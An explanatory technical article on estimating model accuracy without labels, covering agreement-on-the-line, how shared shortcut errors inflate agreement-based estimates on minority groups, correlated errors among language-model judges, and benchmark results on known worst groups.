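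Nobody has fully explained why agreement and accuracy follow the same line. The calibration argument does not imply it, since the lines also match for pairs of networks with different architectures, whose agreement often differs from their accuracy. In the 2022 experiments, agreement and accuracy followed different lines for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simplified setting in which networks with a random, fixed first layer predict a number instead of a class. It proves that disagreement and error follow lines with the same slope when there are many more random features than training examples and no penalty on large weights. But the intercepts can differ, and a wrong intercept biases every estimate.

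### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues built two estimators on these regularities. ALine-S, the simpler one, has four steps:

1. Measure the accuracy of each model on labelled source data that it did not train on.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the source inputs and on the target inputs.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement. Call its slope a and its intercept b.
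4. Apply the same line to each model's source accuracy:

estimated accuracy = Φ( a × probit of source accuracy + b )

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2. A model with 96.1% source accuracy, as in the invented example, has a probit of 1.76. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.2 gives 1.39, and Φ(1.39) is about 91.7%.

This is an estimate of accuracy on the whole target. If the accuracies on the two invented groups stayed at 98% and 60%, the estimate would be right for a target with about one minority example in six, but it would not show that minority accuracy was 60%. To estimate minority accuracy, the developer would have to measure agreement on the minority examples alone and fit a separate line.

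ALine-S uses the model's target predictions only to help fit the line. ALine-D also takes into account how the particular model agrees with the others on the target. For models f and f′, with every quantity converted to a probit,

average target accuracy of f and f′ = target agreement + a × (average source accuracy − source agreement)

The term in brackets corrects for pairs of models that agree more or less often than they are right. Suppose two models have source accuracies of 96.1% and 95%, and agree on 97% of the source inputs and 93% of the target inputs. They agree more often than they are right on the source inputs, so the equation lowers the 93% to an estimated average target accuracy of about 90.6%.

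Each pair provides one such equation, and the unknowns are the models' target accuracies. With 20 models there are 190 equations for 20 unknowns. ALine-D solves the equations by least squares, then converts the solutions from probits back to accuracies. It needs at least three models, because a single pair gives only the average of two accuracies.

If every pair lies exactly on the agreement line, the two estimators give the same answer. Otherwise, ALine-D lowers the estimate for a model whose pairs tend to fall below the line. With 20 models, the least-squares equations give a correction of about 2.1 times the average distance of the model's pairs from the line. If the pairs of the 96.1% model fell 0.05 below it on average, ALine-D would estimate 90.0% instead of 91.7%.

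### Measured errors in 2022

Baek and colleagues compared their estimators with ATC and the disagreement rule. The table gives mean estimation errors in percentage points. Fog, snow and saturation are artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, and ImageNetV2 is a new test set for ImageNet.

| Target | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Disagreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
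| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| fMoW | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| RxRx1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

On the first eight targets, where agreement lies close to a line, ALine-D's error was usually about two points or less. ATC did nearly as well on most of them and better on ImageNetV2. CIFAR-10.2 is the exception. The four-point gap between its two lines accounts for ALine-S's error there.

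The linear relationship does not hold on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. ALine-D's errors rose to about five points, while ATC's were about 12. Baek and colleagues conclude that ALine-D beats earlier methods even when the relationship isn't linear, but average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam, with an error of 4.5 points.

None of these targets isolates a group where a known shortcut fails, so low errors on them do not show that the estimators work for minority groups.

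### Checking the line without labels

A developer using ATC has no way to tell from the method whether its estimate is reliable on a particular target. With agreement-on-the-line, the developer can at least check whether agreement lies on a line. In 2022 this check would have flagged Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where R² was 0.226 and 0.424 respectively.

Passing the check does not guarantee a good estimate, because no check on inputs alone can rule out a change in the target labels, as the impossibility result shows. Lee and colleagues saw this in their experiments with simple networks. Disagreement followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, corrupted ImageNet images and Camelyon17, but prediction error did not clearly follow one on the ImageNet images or Camelyon17. They attribute the difference to changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

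The check also has to be strict. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, a 2024 paper on large pretrained models, set a minimum R² of 0.95 for agreement. Twelve targets failed the check, and ATC beat ALine-D on 11 of them. One was a set of blurred images with an R² of 0.93, just below the minimum. ALine-D's error there was 66% of the true accuracy, while ATC's was 25%.

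ALine-S did better than ATC on 14 of the 16 targets that passed. Its errors were still between 10% and 14% on four sets of pictures of household and office objects, so a strong linear fit did not always produce a precise estimate.

When the check fails, adapting the models may restore the line. Kim and colleagues used test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to the unlabelled inputs it is processing. One such method, TENT, makes a network's predictions more certain by changing the layers that rescale its internal features. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, networks with 92% to 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from 10% to 50%. After TENT, both accuracy and agreement lay almost perfectly on a line, and the estimation error fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. On Camelyon17, the R² of agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.97.

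The adapted networks came close to the simple case with two bell curves. Before adaptation, noise shifted the class centres in the network's internal features in new directions. After adaptation, noise mainly changed the scale of the centres and left their directions almost unchanged. The theory predicts a slope of 0.75 from this change, and the measured slope was 0.78. However, the resulting estimates apply to the adapted models, so they are of little use to a developer who plans to deploy the original.

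### Choosing the set of models

A developer usually wants to evaluate one model and has to obtain the others for comparison, but a few may be enough. When Baek and colleagues varied the number of models from three to several hundred, ALine-D's error on foggy CIFAR-10 images stayed below 1.8 points. On ImageNetV2, the error started at about 2.5 points and fell slightly as they added models. On CIFAR-10.1, it dropped quickly and was low with a small set.

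Saving copies of one network at different stages of training avoids the need to train others. The copies differ in accuracy, which the method needs to fit a line. ALine-D's error was larger with these copies than with independently trained networks, at 2.2 points compared with 1.1 on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 compared with 2.1 on ImageNetV2.

Mixing architectures has no consistent effect on the estimates. Sets of 20 networks with varied architectures gave better estimates than sets of 20 with the same architecture on CIFAR-10.1 and on foggy images, but on satellite images, ten networks with the same architecture gave better estimates than ten with varied architectures.

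### Fine-tuned foundation models

The choice of models matters much more for foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets and then fine-tune, often briefly, for a particular task. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model start nearly identical, so their errors on the target data may stay too similar for agreement to give a good estimate of accuracy.

The 2024 experiments compared three ways of making the copies differ. The first gave each copy a different random head, the final layer that turns the model's internal features into predictions. The second presented the training examples to each copy in a different order, and the third trained each copy on a different random tenth of the data. The table gives ALine-D's percentage errors. The image results come from training only the head, on top of features from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and text.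 The text results come from fine-tuning all the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

| Target | Random heads | Different order | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

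Random heads worked best on all four. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often on the target as on the source. The agreement line then had a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0, which makes ALine-S return the source accuracy almost unchanged. The line's R² can still be high, so the label-free check would not reveal the problem.

This reverses the order in Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, where copies trained on different images followed the disagreement rule more closely than copies with different starting weights. The disagreement rule requires the right level of agreement on one dataset, while agreement-on-the-line requires agreement to fall by the right amount from source to target. All three sources of randomness produced matching lines for an ordinary image network trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data.

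Random heads are not always best. When GPT2 wrote out its answers instead of marking them in a passage, all three kinds of randomness were enough. In one test that trained only the heads of GPT2-Medium, the error was 5.3% for copies trained on different data and 5.9% for copies with random heads. The advantage of random heads has been observed but not proven, and copies with different heads on the same features may still rely on the same shortcut.

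Combining several foundation models also provides variety. Language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, fine-tuned on the same task, fell on a common accuracy line, and their agreement followed it. With this mixture, ALine-D's error was 3.6% for questions about Reddit posts, compared with 19.1% for ATC. Vision models pretrained on different image collections can follow different accuracy lines, which makes them harder to combine. The method also failed for OLMo, a language model with seven billion parameters, when the copies were snapshots from its general training without fine-tuning for the task.

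### Comparing models from different developers

More recent work compares the model with one that its developer did not train. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing estimators for relying only on the model under evaluation, and adds guidance from a separate foundation model. The criticism is not quite accurate for agreement-based estimators, which always use a second model, but that model has usually learned from the same training data.

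*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) scores a language model's answer by how low a probability a second model assigns to it. The method is designed for confident errors, which the first model's own probabilities cannot reveal. It gives each answer a score, so a developer would still need a rule, such as a threshold fitted on labelled data, to convert the scores into an accuracy.

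A model's rate of agreement with the majority vote can be used directly as an estimate of its accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models, each in two modes, on reading the direction of symbols in eye charts. Any two models agreed only modestly, but each one's agreement with the majority answer was close to its accuracy. For GPT, Grok and Gemini in their fast modes, agreement was 97.2%, 67.7% and 44.2%, and accuracy was 97.0%, 64.1% and 43.0%. The estimates are slightly too high partly because each model's own answers count towards the majority. They are close because the majority was nearly always right on these charts, which the researchers could confirm only with the answer key.

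## Why agreement overstates accuracy when models share a shortcut

The majority answer was nearly always right on the eye charts, but it can be mostly wrong on a minority group. Classifiers that have all learned to use the background tend to misclassify the same waterbirds on land, which inflates any accuracy estimate based on their agreement.

### The shared-error calculation

The disagreement rule overestimates accuracy when two models share more than half of their errors. Suppose that each errs on 40% of the minority group in the invented example, and that both are wrong on 36%. Each is then wrong alone on only 4%, so they disagree on 8%, and the rule gives an accuracy of 92% instead of 60%. With e for the error rate and b for the share of examples on which both models are wrong,

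estimated accuracy − true accuracy = 2b − e

which is 32 points here.

A shortcut can easily cause that much overlap. Suppose that every model trained on these data misclassifies the same 36% of the minority photographs because it relies more on the background than on the bird, and that the models err independently on about 7% of the rest. This gives the 40% error rate and the 36% overlap. Training more models of the same kind would not help, because any two would have the same overlap.

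The problem would also be hard to notice on source data. If the models' majority errors satisfy the rule, the models disagree on 190 majority examples and 40 minority examples, or 2.3% of the source, while their true error rate is 3.9%. A developer who tested the rule on labelled source data would find it off by 1.6 points overall and would not see that it is off by 32 points on the minority. ALine-D lowers its estimates for models that agree more often than they are right, but it measures this excess on the source, where it is small. With a slope of 1, its correction would reduce the minority estimate only from 92% to 88%.

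### A curve in place of the line

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested agreement on six datasets with known shortcuts, each containing a majority and a minority subpopulation. In three of the datasets the subpopulation is correlated with the label, and in the other three the minority is merely rare.

| Dataset | Task | Majority / minority | Composition of training data |
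|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoors / outdoors | 88% of cats indoors, 88% of dogs outdoors |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water / land background | 80% of waterbirds on water, 80% of landbirds on land |
| Modified CIFAR-4, version 1 | moves by air or on land | vehicle / animal | 90% of "air" images are planes, 90% of "land" images are horses |
| PACS | seven kinds of object | photo / cartoon | 67% photos, unrelated to label |
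| OfficeHome | 65 kinds of object | product photo / clip art | 83% product photos, unrelated to label |
| Modified CIFAR-4, version 2 | moves by air or on land | vehicle / animal | 90% vehicles, unrelated to label |

For each dataset, they trained 500 networks, one for each combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. They plotted each network's accuracy on the minority against its accuracy on the majority.

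The points fell close to a single curve, which Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape". When the data contained a shortcut, the curve bent so strongly that networks with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy over part of the range. Over the rest, both rose together. The curve appeared for every architecture and training length, for both pretrained networks and those trained from scratch, and for three training methods designed to cope with distribution shift. It also appeared when three image styles from PACS were equally common in training, so it does not require a rare subpopulation.

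Agreement-on-the-line works with probits, so a curve on the ordinary scale is not necessarily a problem for it. The probit transform straightened the curve on the three datasets without a shortcut, but not on the three with one.

For example, suppose a model adds up evidence from the bird and evidence from the background, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. In majority photographs the two point the same way, so the probit of majority accuracy is their sum. In minority photographs they conflict, so the probit of minority accuracy is the bird evidence minus the background evidence.

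| Model | Bird evidence | Background evidence | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 69% | 54% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 96% | 46% |
| C | 1.5 | 1.0 | 99% | 69% |

The model gains mostly background evidence between A and B, and mostly bird evidence between B and C. A straight line through A and C on the probit scale would predict a minority accuracy of 63% for model B, which is 17 points too high.

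Liang and colleagues also varied the strength of the shortcut, using the first version of Modified CIFAR-4. Every training set had 10,000 images, split evenly between the two classes, with 6,000 images of vehicles and 4,000 of animals overall. They changed only the proportion of vehicles to animals within each class, and tested every network on the same images. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger. The minority was equally common each time, so its rarity cannot explain the difference.

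Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They prove that when the two classes are equally common, and so are the two subpopulations, the difference in accuracy between the subpopulations is

(difference between the classes in their majority share) × (difference between the classes in recall)

If 80% of one class and 20% of the other belong to the majority, and the model recognises 95% of the first class and 65% of the second, the accuracy gap between the majority and the minority is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. But the proof assumes that images of one class look the same in both subpopulations. This rules out backgrounds that visibly differ between the subpopulations, so the theorem covers the effect of an uneven mix of classes but not the effect of the shortcut.

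### Agreement above accuracy

Liang and colleagues plotted agreement on the minority against agreement on the majority for 500 random pairs of networks on each dataset, and compared this curve with the one for accuracy. When the data had no shortcut, the two curves nearly coincided, as agreement-on-the-line predicts. On all three datasets with a shortcut, both curves were moon-shaped, but the agreement curve was higher. Liang and colleagues conclude that agreement-based estimates would be systematically too high on such data.

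They suggest that networks of all levels of accuracy pick up the same shortcut to varying degrees, and so make similar errors. This fits the calculation above, but they did not count how many errors the networks shared. They also plot the gap without giving its size in points.

The subpopulations studied are also broader than the groups that determine worst-group accuracy. In the Waterbirds experiment, the minority is all photographs with a land background, including those of landbirds, which the shortcut helps a model classify. The gap between agreement and accuracy is probably larger for waterbirds on land alone, because excluding landbirds would raise the proportion of photographs that the models misclassify in the same way.

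### Whether the line check gives a warning

A shortcut bends the agreement curve too, so the label-free check for a straight line might reveal the problem. However, Liang and colleagues do not report how well a line fits their agreement points, and a line can fit a curve well enough to pass the check. A line fitted to the parabola y = x² between 0 and 1 has an R² of 0.94, slightly below the minimum of 0.95 used in the 2024 experiments on foundation models. Between 0.5 and 1.5, where the parabola is straighter, the R² is 0.98 and the curve would pass. A developer with ten similar models sees only a short stretch of the curve, which will usually look straight.

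The check can also fail when the points do lie on a line. In the earlier example, the models all misclassify the same 36% of minority photographs because of the background. Suppose their error rate on the other minority photographs ranges from 2% for the best pair of models to 10% for the worst, their majority error rate is half as high, and these errors are independent in both groups. Agreement on the minority is then almost perfectly linear in agreement on the source, with an R² above 0.99. For a model with a 6% error rate on the other minority photographs, ALine-S would estimate a minority accuracy of about 94%, but the true accuracy is 60%. The shared errors raise minority agreement by a similar amount for every pair, so the line shifts upward but stays straight.

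The developer would need some labels from the group to find out how far the agreement line is above the accuracy line.

### Shared errors among large language models

We might expect two copies of one network, trained on the same images, to fail together more often than models from different companies do. Several large studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures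 were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

With more than two options, the disagreement formula needs one more term. Let m be the share of joint errors on which the two models give the same wrong answer:

disagreement = 2 × (e − b) + b × (1 − m)

When there are several wrong answers to choose from, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which makes joint errors less harmful to the estimate. This helps less as m, the rate at which two wrong models give the same answer, approaches 1. Suppose two models each have 70% accuracy and share 80% of their errors. If they chose among three wrong answers at random, the disagreement rule would estimate 72% accuracy. If they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the Helm rate, it would estimate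 78%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust agreement for the models' accuracy:

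similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracy, if their errors were independent. In the invented minority group, the two models are each 60% accurate and agree on 92% of examples. They would agree on 52% by chance, so their similarity is 0.83. Goel and colleagues, whose full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer can measure agreement without labels, but calculating expected agreement requires the models' accuracy, which is unknown.

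These similarities also bias estimates when one model grades another. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but the smaller model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The same judge marked 67% of a Llama model's answers correct, compared with its multiple-choice score of 51%.

Models newer than those in these 2025 studies also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses. The models included GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. On the RewardBench dataset, these three were right 92% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

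Since each choice has two options, these figures are enough to calculate what the disagreement rule would estimate. With ρ for the error correlation, and treating the judges in each set as equally accurate,

disagreement = 2 × e × (1 − e) × (1 − ρ)

| Dataset | Judges | True accuracy | Error correlation | Estimate from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 64% |
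| RewardBench | three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 87% |
| RewardBench | GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 94% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | five small open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 68% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 69% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 84% |

For GPT, Claude and Grok, the correlation between errors was nearly the same on both datasets, but the accuracy estimate was only about two points too high on one and more than twelve on the other. When models are mostly right, they have few errors in common, so even a strong correlation raises the estimate only slightly. This effect grows with the error rate, so a method that gives good estimates on easy data may give estimates that are much too high for a group on which the models do badly.

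Unanimity among more models helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured the panel's independence by

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of models. With an average error correlation of 0.39, nine models count as 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models would count as more than 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) confirmed this with 32 models, which supplied about two effective votes on related tasks.

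All nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Unanimous answers from independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On harder questions, unanimous answers can be wrong more often than right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three ordinary benchmarks and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, an expert-level benchmark.

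Agreement among a single model's repeated answers can also overstate its accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. At least four-fifths of the answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those.

These shared errors may have causes other than a shortcut. The models may find the same questions hard, or have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Some shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, they would account for over a third of the errors of a judge with 92% measured accuracy, and nearly every good judge would share them. Hossain and colleagues found that correlations between the frontier models barely changed on RewardBench when they adjusted for how hard each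 item was for weaker models, but they could not identify the cause. Kohli's results come closest to showing a common bias. When all nine models were wrong, 51% of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction that was not there, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions. Shared errors inflate the agreement that the estimator uses, whatever their cause.

### Choosing models that differ more

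Comparing models that have less in common can make the disagreement rule underestimate accuracy, because the rule is accurate only when the models' errors overlap by a particular amount. Among the pairs tested by Hossain and colleagues, a frontier model and a small open-weight model had an error correlation of 0.07. If one judge is right 92% of the time and another 66%, that correlation means they disagree on about 35% of the items, although their average error rate is 21%. A developer using the rule would underestimate their average accuracy by 14 points.

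Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to find dissimilar models without labels. They measured the distance between 38 models by compressing their responses to open-ended prompts, since two texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together. They then removed the part of the distance that came only from how often each character occurs. On ten separate benchmarks, the chance-corrected rate of shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. How much the responses differed in meaning made almost no difference to this rate. The most distant pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, and Tieman and Markou did not use the measure to estimate accuracy.

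### Training models to disagree

Instead of looking for a different model, a developer can train one. D-BAT, a method from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, begins with an ordinary model. It then trains a second one to minimise

(error in predicting the source labels) + α × (agreement with the first model on unlabelled target data)

where α sets the weight of the second term. If the first model classifies by the background, the second can fit the source labels and still disagree on waterbirds on land by using the bird.

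The reasoning behind D-BAT gives an upper bound on the first model's target error. Suppose some possible model is right on both the source and the target. That model fits the source, and its disagreement with the first model on the target equals the first model's error there. The largest target disagreement between the first model and any model that fits the source is therefore at least as high as that error. Pagliardini and colleagues call the second model's disagreement a good proxy for the unknown error.

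This limit on the error can be very pessimistic. In the invented minority group, the first model's error is 40%, so a second model that was always right would disagree with it on 40% of examples. A second model that always gave the opposite answer would disagree on 100%, and it could still fit the source data well if the source had few minority examples. In practice, training may also stop short of the largest disagreement, and then the result is not guaranteed to be a limit.

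DivDis, the method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, gives one network several output layers, or heads, and trains them to make predictions on target images that are as statistically independent as possible. It doesn't train them to disagree on every image, because a head that always contradicts another still relies on the same feature. Independence makes the heads' agreement useless as a measure of accuracy. If two independent heads each label half of the target photographs as waterbirds, they agree on 50% of them, even if one head is right about every photograph.

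DivDis can include a loss term that pushes its heads' predictions towards chosen class proportions, such as those of the source, to stop a head from giving every image the same label. If the target contains only one group, such as waterbirds on land, every image has the same correct label, so this term would penalise the correct head.

Both methods were tested on suitable data. Pagliardini and colleagues used Waterbirds, and *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis) used Waterbirds and CelebA. But the experiments measured whether the new models were more robust, not whether disagreement predicted the original model's accuracy. DivDis also needs target labels, 16 by default, to choose between heads. It picks the images on which the heads differ most, and showing a developer which images to label first may be the best use of disagreement here.

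### Straightening the line by adapting the models

Kim and colleagues used test-time adaptation in 2023 to restore broken agreement lines, but this addresses a different problem. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, adapting the models with TENT also reduced ALine-D's mean error from 13.5 points to 2.3. ATC's error fell almost as much, from 14.9 to 3.0, so part of the gain comes from the adapted models' accuracy being easier to estimate by any method. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, ALine-D did not improve; its error was 2.8 points before adaptation and 3.0 after. A method that adapted only the final classification layer restored the line much less well than methods that changed the network's internal features.

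Kim and colleagues tested nine shifts, including corrupted images, new versions of old test sets and data from new hospitals and camera locations. None involved a dataset like Waterbirds or CelebA, where a known shortcut reverses. The method may not carry over to these datasets, because adaptation realigns the network's features without labels and has no direct way to detect that waterbirds now appear on land backgrounds. TENT also makes predictions more certain, which may reinforce mistakes the models already share.

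Straightening the line could even be harmful. If adaptation removed the bend in the agreement curve but left the curve above the accuracy curve, the estimate would still be too high, and the line check would no longer flag it.

### An outside model as the reference

The remaining approach is to bring in a foundation model, which may not have the same shortcut. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* does this with a method called FRAP, using CLIP or a similar network, SigLIP. FRAP has four steps:

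1. Adjust the foundation model's temperature until its probabilities on the target are as close as possible to those of the classifier.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score each image by how well the classifier's probabilities match this average.
4. Count the scores above a threshold fitted on labelled source data, as in ATC.

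FRAP with CLIP had a mean error of 6.5 points over 18 combinations of dataset and type of shift, compared with 7.3 for FRAP with SigLIP, 6.7 for the thresholded version of confidence optimal transport, and about 8.5 for ATC. The foundation model's knowledge helps less than these figures suggest, because FRAP's error was only 8.1 points when random probabilities replaced the foundation model's.

The datasets include handwritten digits, satellite images, corrupted photographs and the unseen subtypes of BREEDS, but none has a known spurious correlation. On a minority group, the first two steps could work against the method. Suppose the classifier gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird in a forest, and CLIP gives "waterbird" 0.70. The confidence-weighted average gives "landbird" 0.67, so the reference also favors the wrong label. The image's score is 0.66, lower than the 0.81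 it would have been if CLIP had given "landbird" 0.70, but the threshold determines whether the image counts as an error.

The temperature step can further reduce the effect of CLIP's disagreement with the classifier. Changing the temperature never changes which class CLIP ranks highest. If the two models confidently disagree on most of the target data, the step can bring their probabilities closer only by making CLIP less confident. CLIP would then have the least influence where the classifier most needed correcting. CLIP may also rely on the shortcut itself, since it was trained on pictures in which waterbirds usually appear near water.

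## How the estimators perform on known worst groups

Researchers have tested most label-free estimators on corrupted images, new test sets or unfamiliar subtypes, where no known shortcut reverses. *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, also includes the known worst groups of Waterbirds, CelebA and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert. The estimators did much worse on these groups than on corrupted images, and some ranked the models almost exactly backwards.

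The benchmark has 1,444 trained models, 29 target datasets and ten estimators. For each of the three datasets with a worst group, the researchers fine-tuned six pretrained networks with five random seeds each, producing 30 networks. Three of the six were ResNet-50s and three were ViT-B/16s. Within each type, one network was pretrained on labelled photographs, one on unlabelled photographs, and one on pairs of images and text.

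The target groups were fixed in advance, using earlier published experiments. They are 642 waterbirds on land, 180 blond men, and 661 X-rays described as those of ill women. The last description is probably incomplete. The CheXpert training and validation sets are the same size as those of Yang and colleagues, so the test set probably also matches theirs, which has 33,419 X-rays. The 661 X-rays would then be about 2% of the test set, but most CheXpert X-rays show some abnormality, so ill women should make up far more than that.

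### Rank correlation as the measure

*ODP-Bench* judges an estimator by how well it ranks models. For n models, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if the estimated order matches the true order, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the estimated order is exactly reversed. The researchers preferred it to R² because a few outliers can inflate R². In one of their examples, R² was 0.91 but the rank correlation was 0.48.

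The benchmark does not report estimation errors in percentage points, so it cannot show how far an estimate for blond men would be from their true accuracy. A high rank correlation can also hide errors in ranking the best models, and those errors matter most to a developer choosing a model. In a test with photographs taken in unfamiliar surroundings, ATC had a rank correlation of 0.95 across all models, but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest.

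### Results on the worst groups

Five of the ten estimators appeared in earlier sections. Among the other five, nuclear norm is higher when predictions are confident and spread over the classes, and MaNo uses a related measure of the predicted probabilities. Neighbourhood invariance measures whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. The dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes are in the network's internal features, and meta-distribution energy is computed from the network's raw outputs. The table gives the rank correlations.

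| Estimator | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.83 | 0.37 | −0.75 | −0.10 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Confidence optimal transport | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.35 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
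| Confidence optimal transport, thresholded | −0.88 | −0.83 | −0.85 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.78 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| MaNo | 0.15 | 0.46 | −0.47 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.79 | not run | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Dispersion score | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.85 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Meta-distribution energy | 0.04 | −0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −0.83 | −0.51 |

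The CivilComments figures are for all 133,782 test comments, so they do not measure performance on a worst group.

*ODP-Bench* calls an estimator effective on a dataset if its rank correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten estimators were effective on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On the worst groups, difference of confidences was effective for Waterbirds and the dispersion score was effective for CheXpert, while no estimator was effective for CelebA. Neither of these two estimators is dependable across datasets, since difference of confidences had a strongly negative correlation on CheXpert and the dispersion score had one on CivilComments.

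A developer who knew that an estimator's correlation was strongly negative could still use the estimator by reversing its ranking. This could work for meta-distribution energy, whose correlation is negative on most of the 29 datasets. But for most of the other estimators, the sign of the correlation changes from one dataset to the next, and finding it for a new target requires labels.

*ODP-Bench* suggests that overconfidence causes the failures. Networks trained in the ordinary way on CelebA tend to classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence, because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. This explanation fits the confident errors that Jones and colleagues measured on the same dataset, but *ODP-Bench* did not measure confidence on the worst groups.

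### The comparison on PACS

To test whether the spurious correlation was responsible, the researchers used PACS, the dataset of seven kinds of object in four styles. They trained networks on three styles and evaluated the estimators on the fourth, one kind of object at a time. Each target contained a single class, as in the worst-group tests, but PACS has no strong spurious correlation between class and style. They used the five estimators that do not need a variety of classes in the target: ATC, difference of confidences, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo and agreement.

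The five estimators did not show this failure for any kind of object. Their average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for each kind, compared with 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. Agreement alone had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 for six of the seven kinds and 0.68 for the other. The researchers conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

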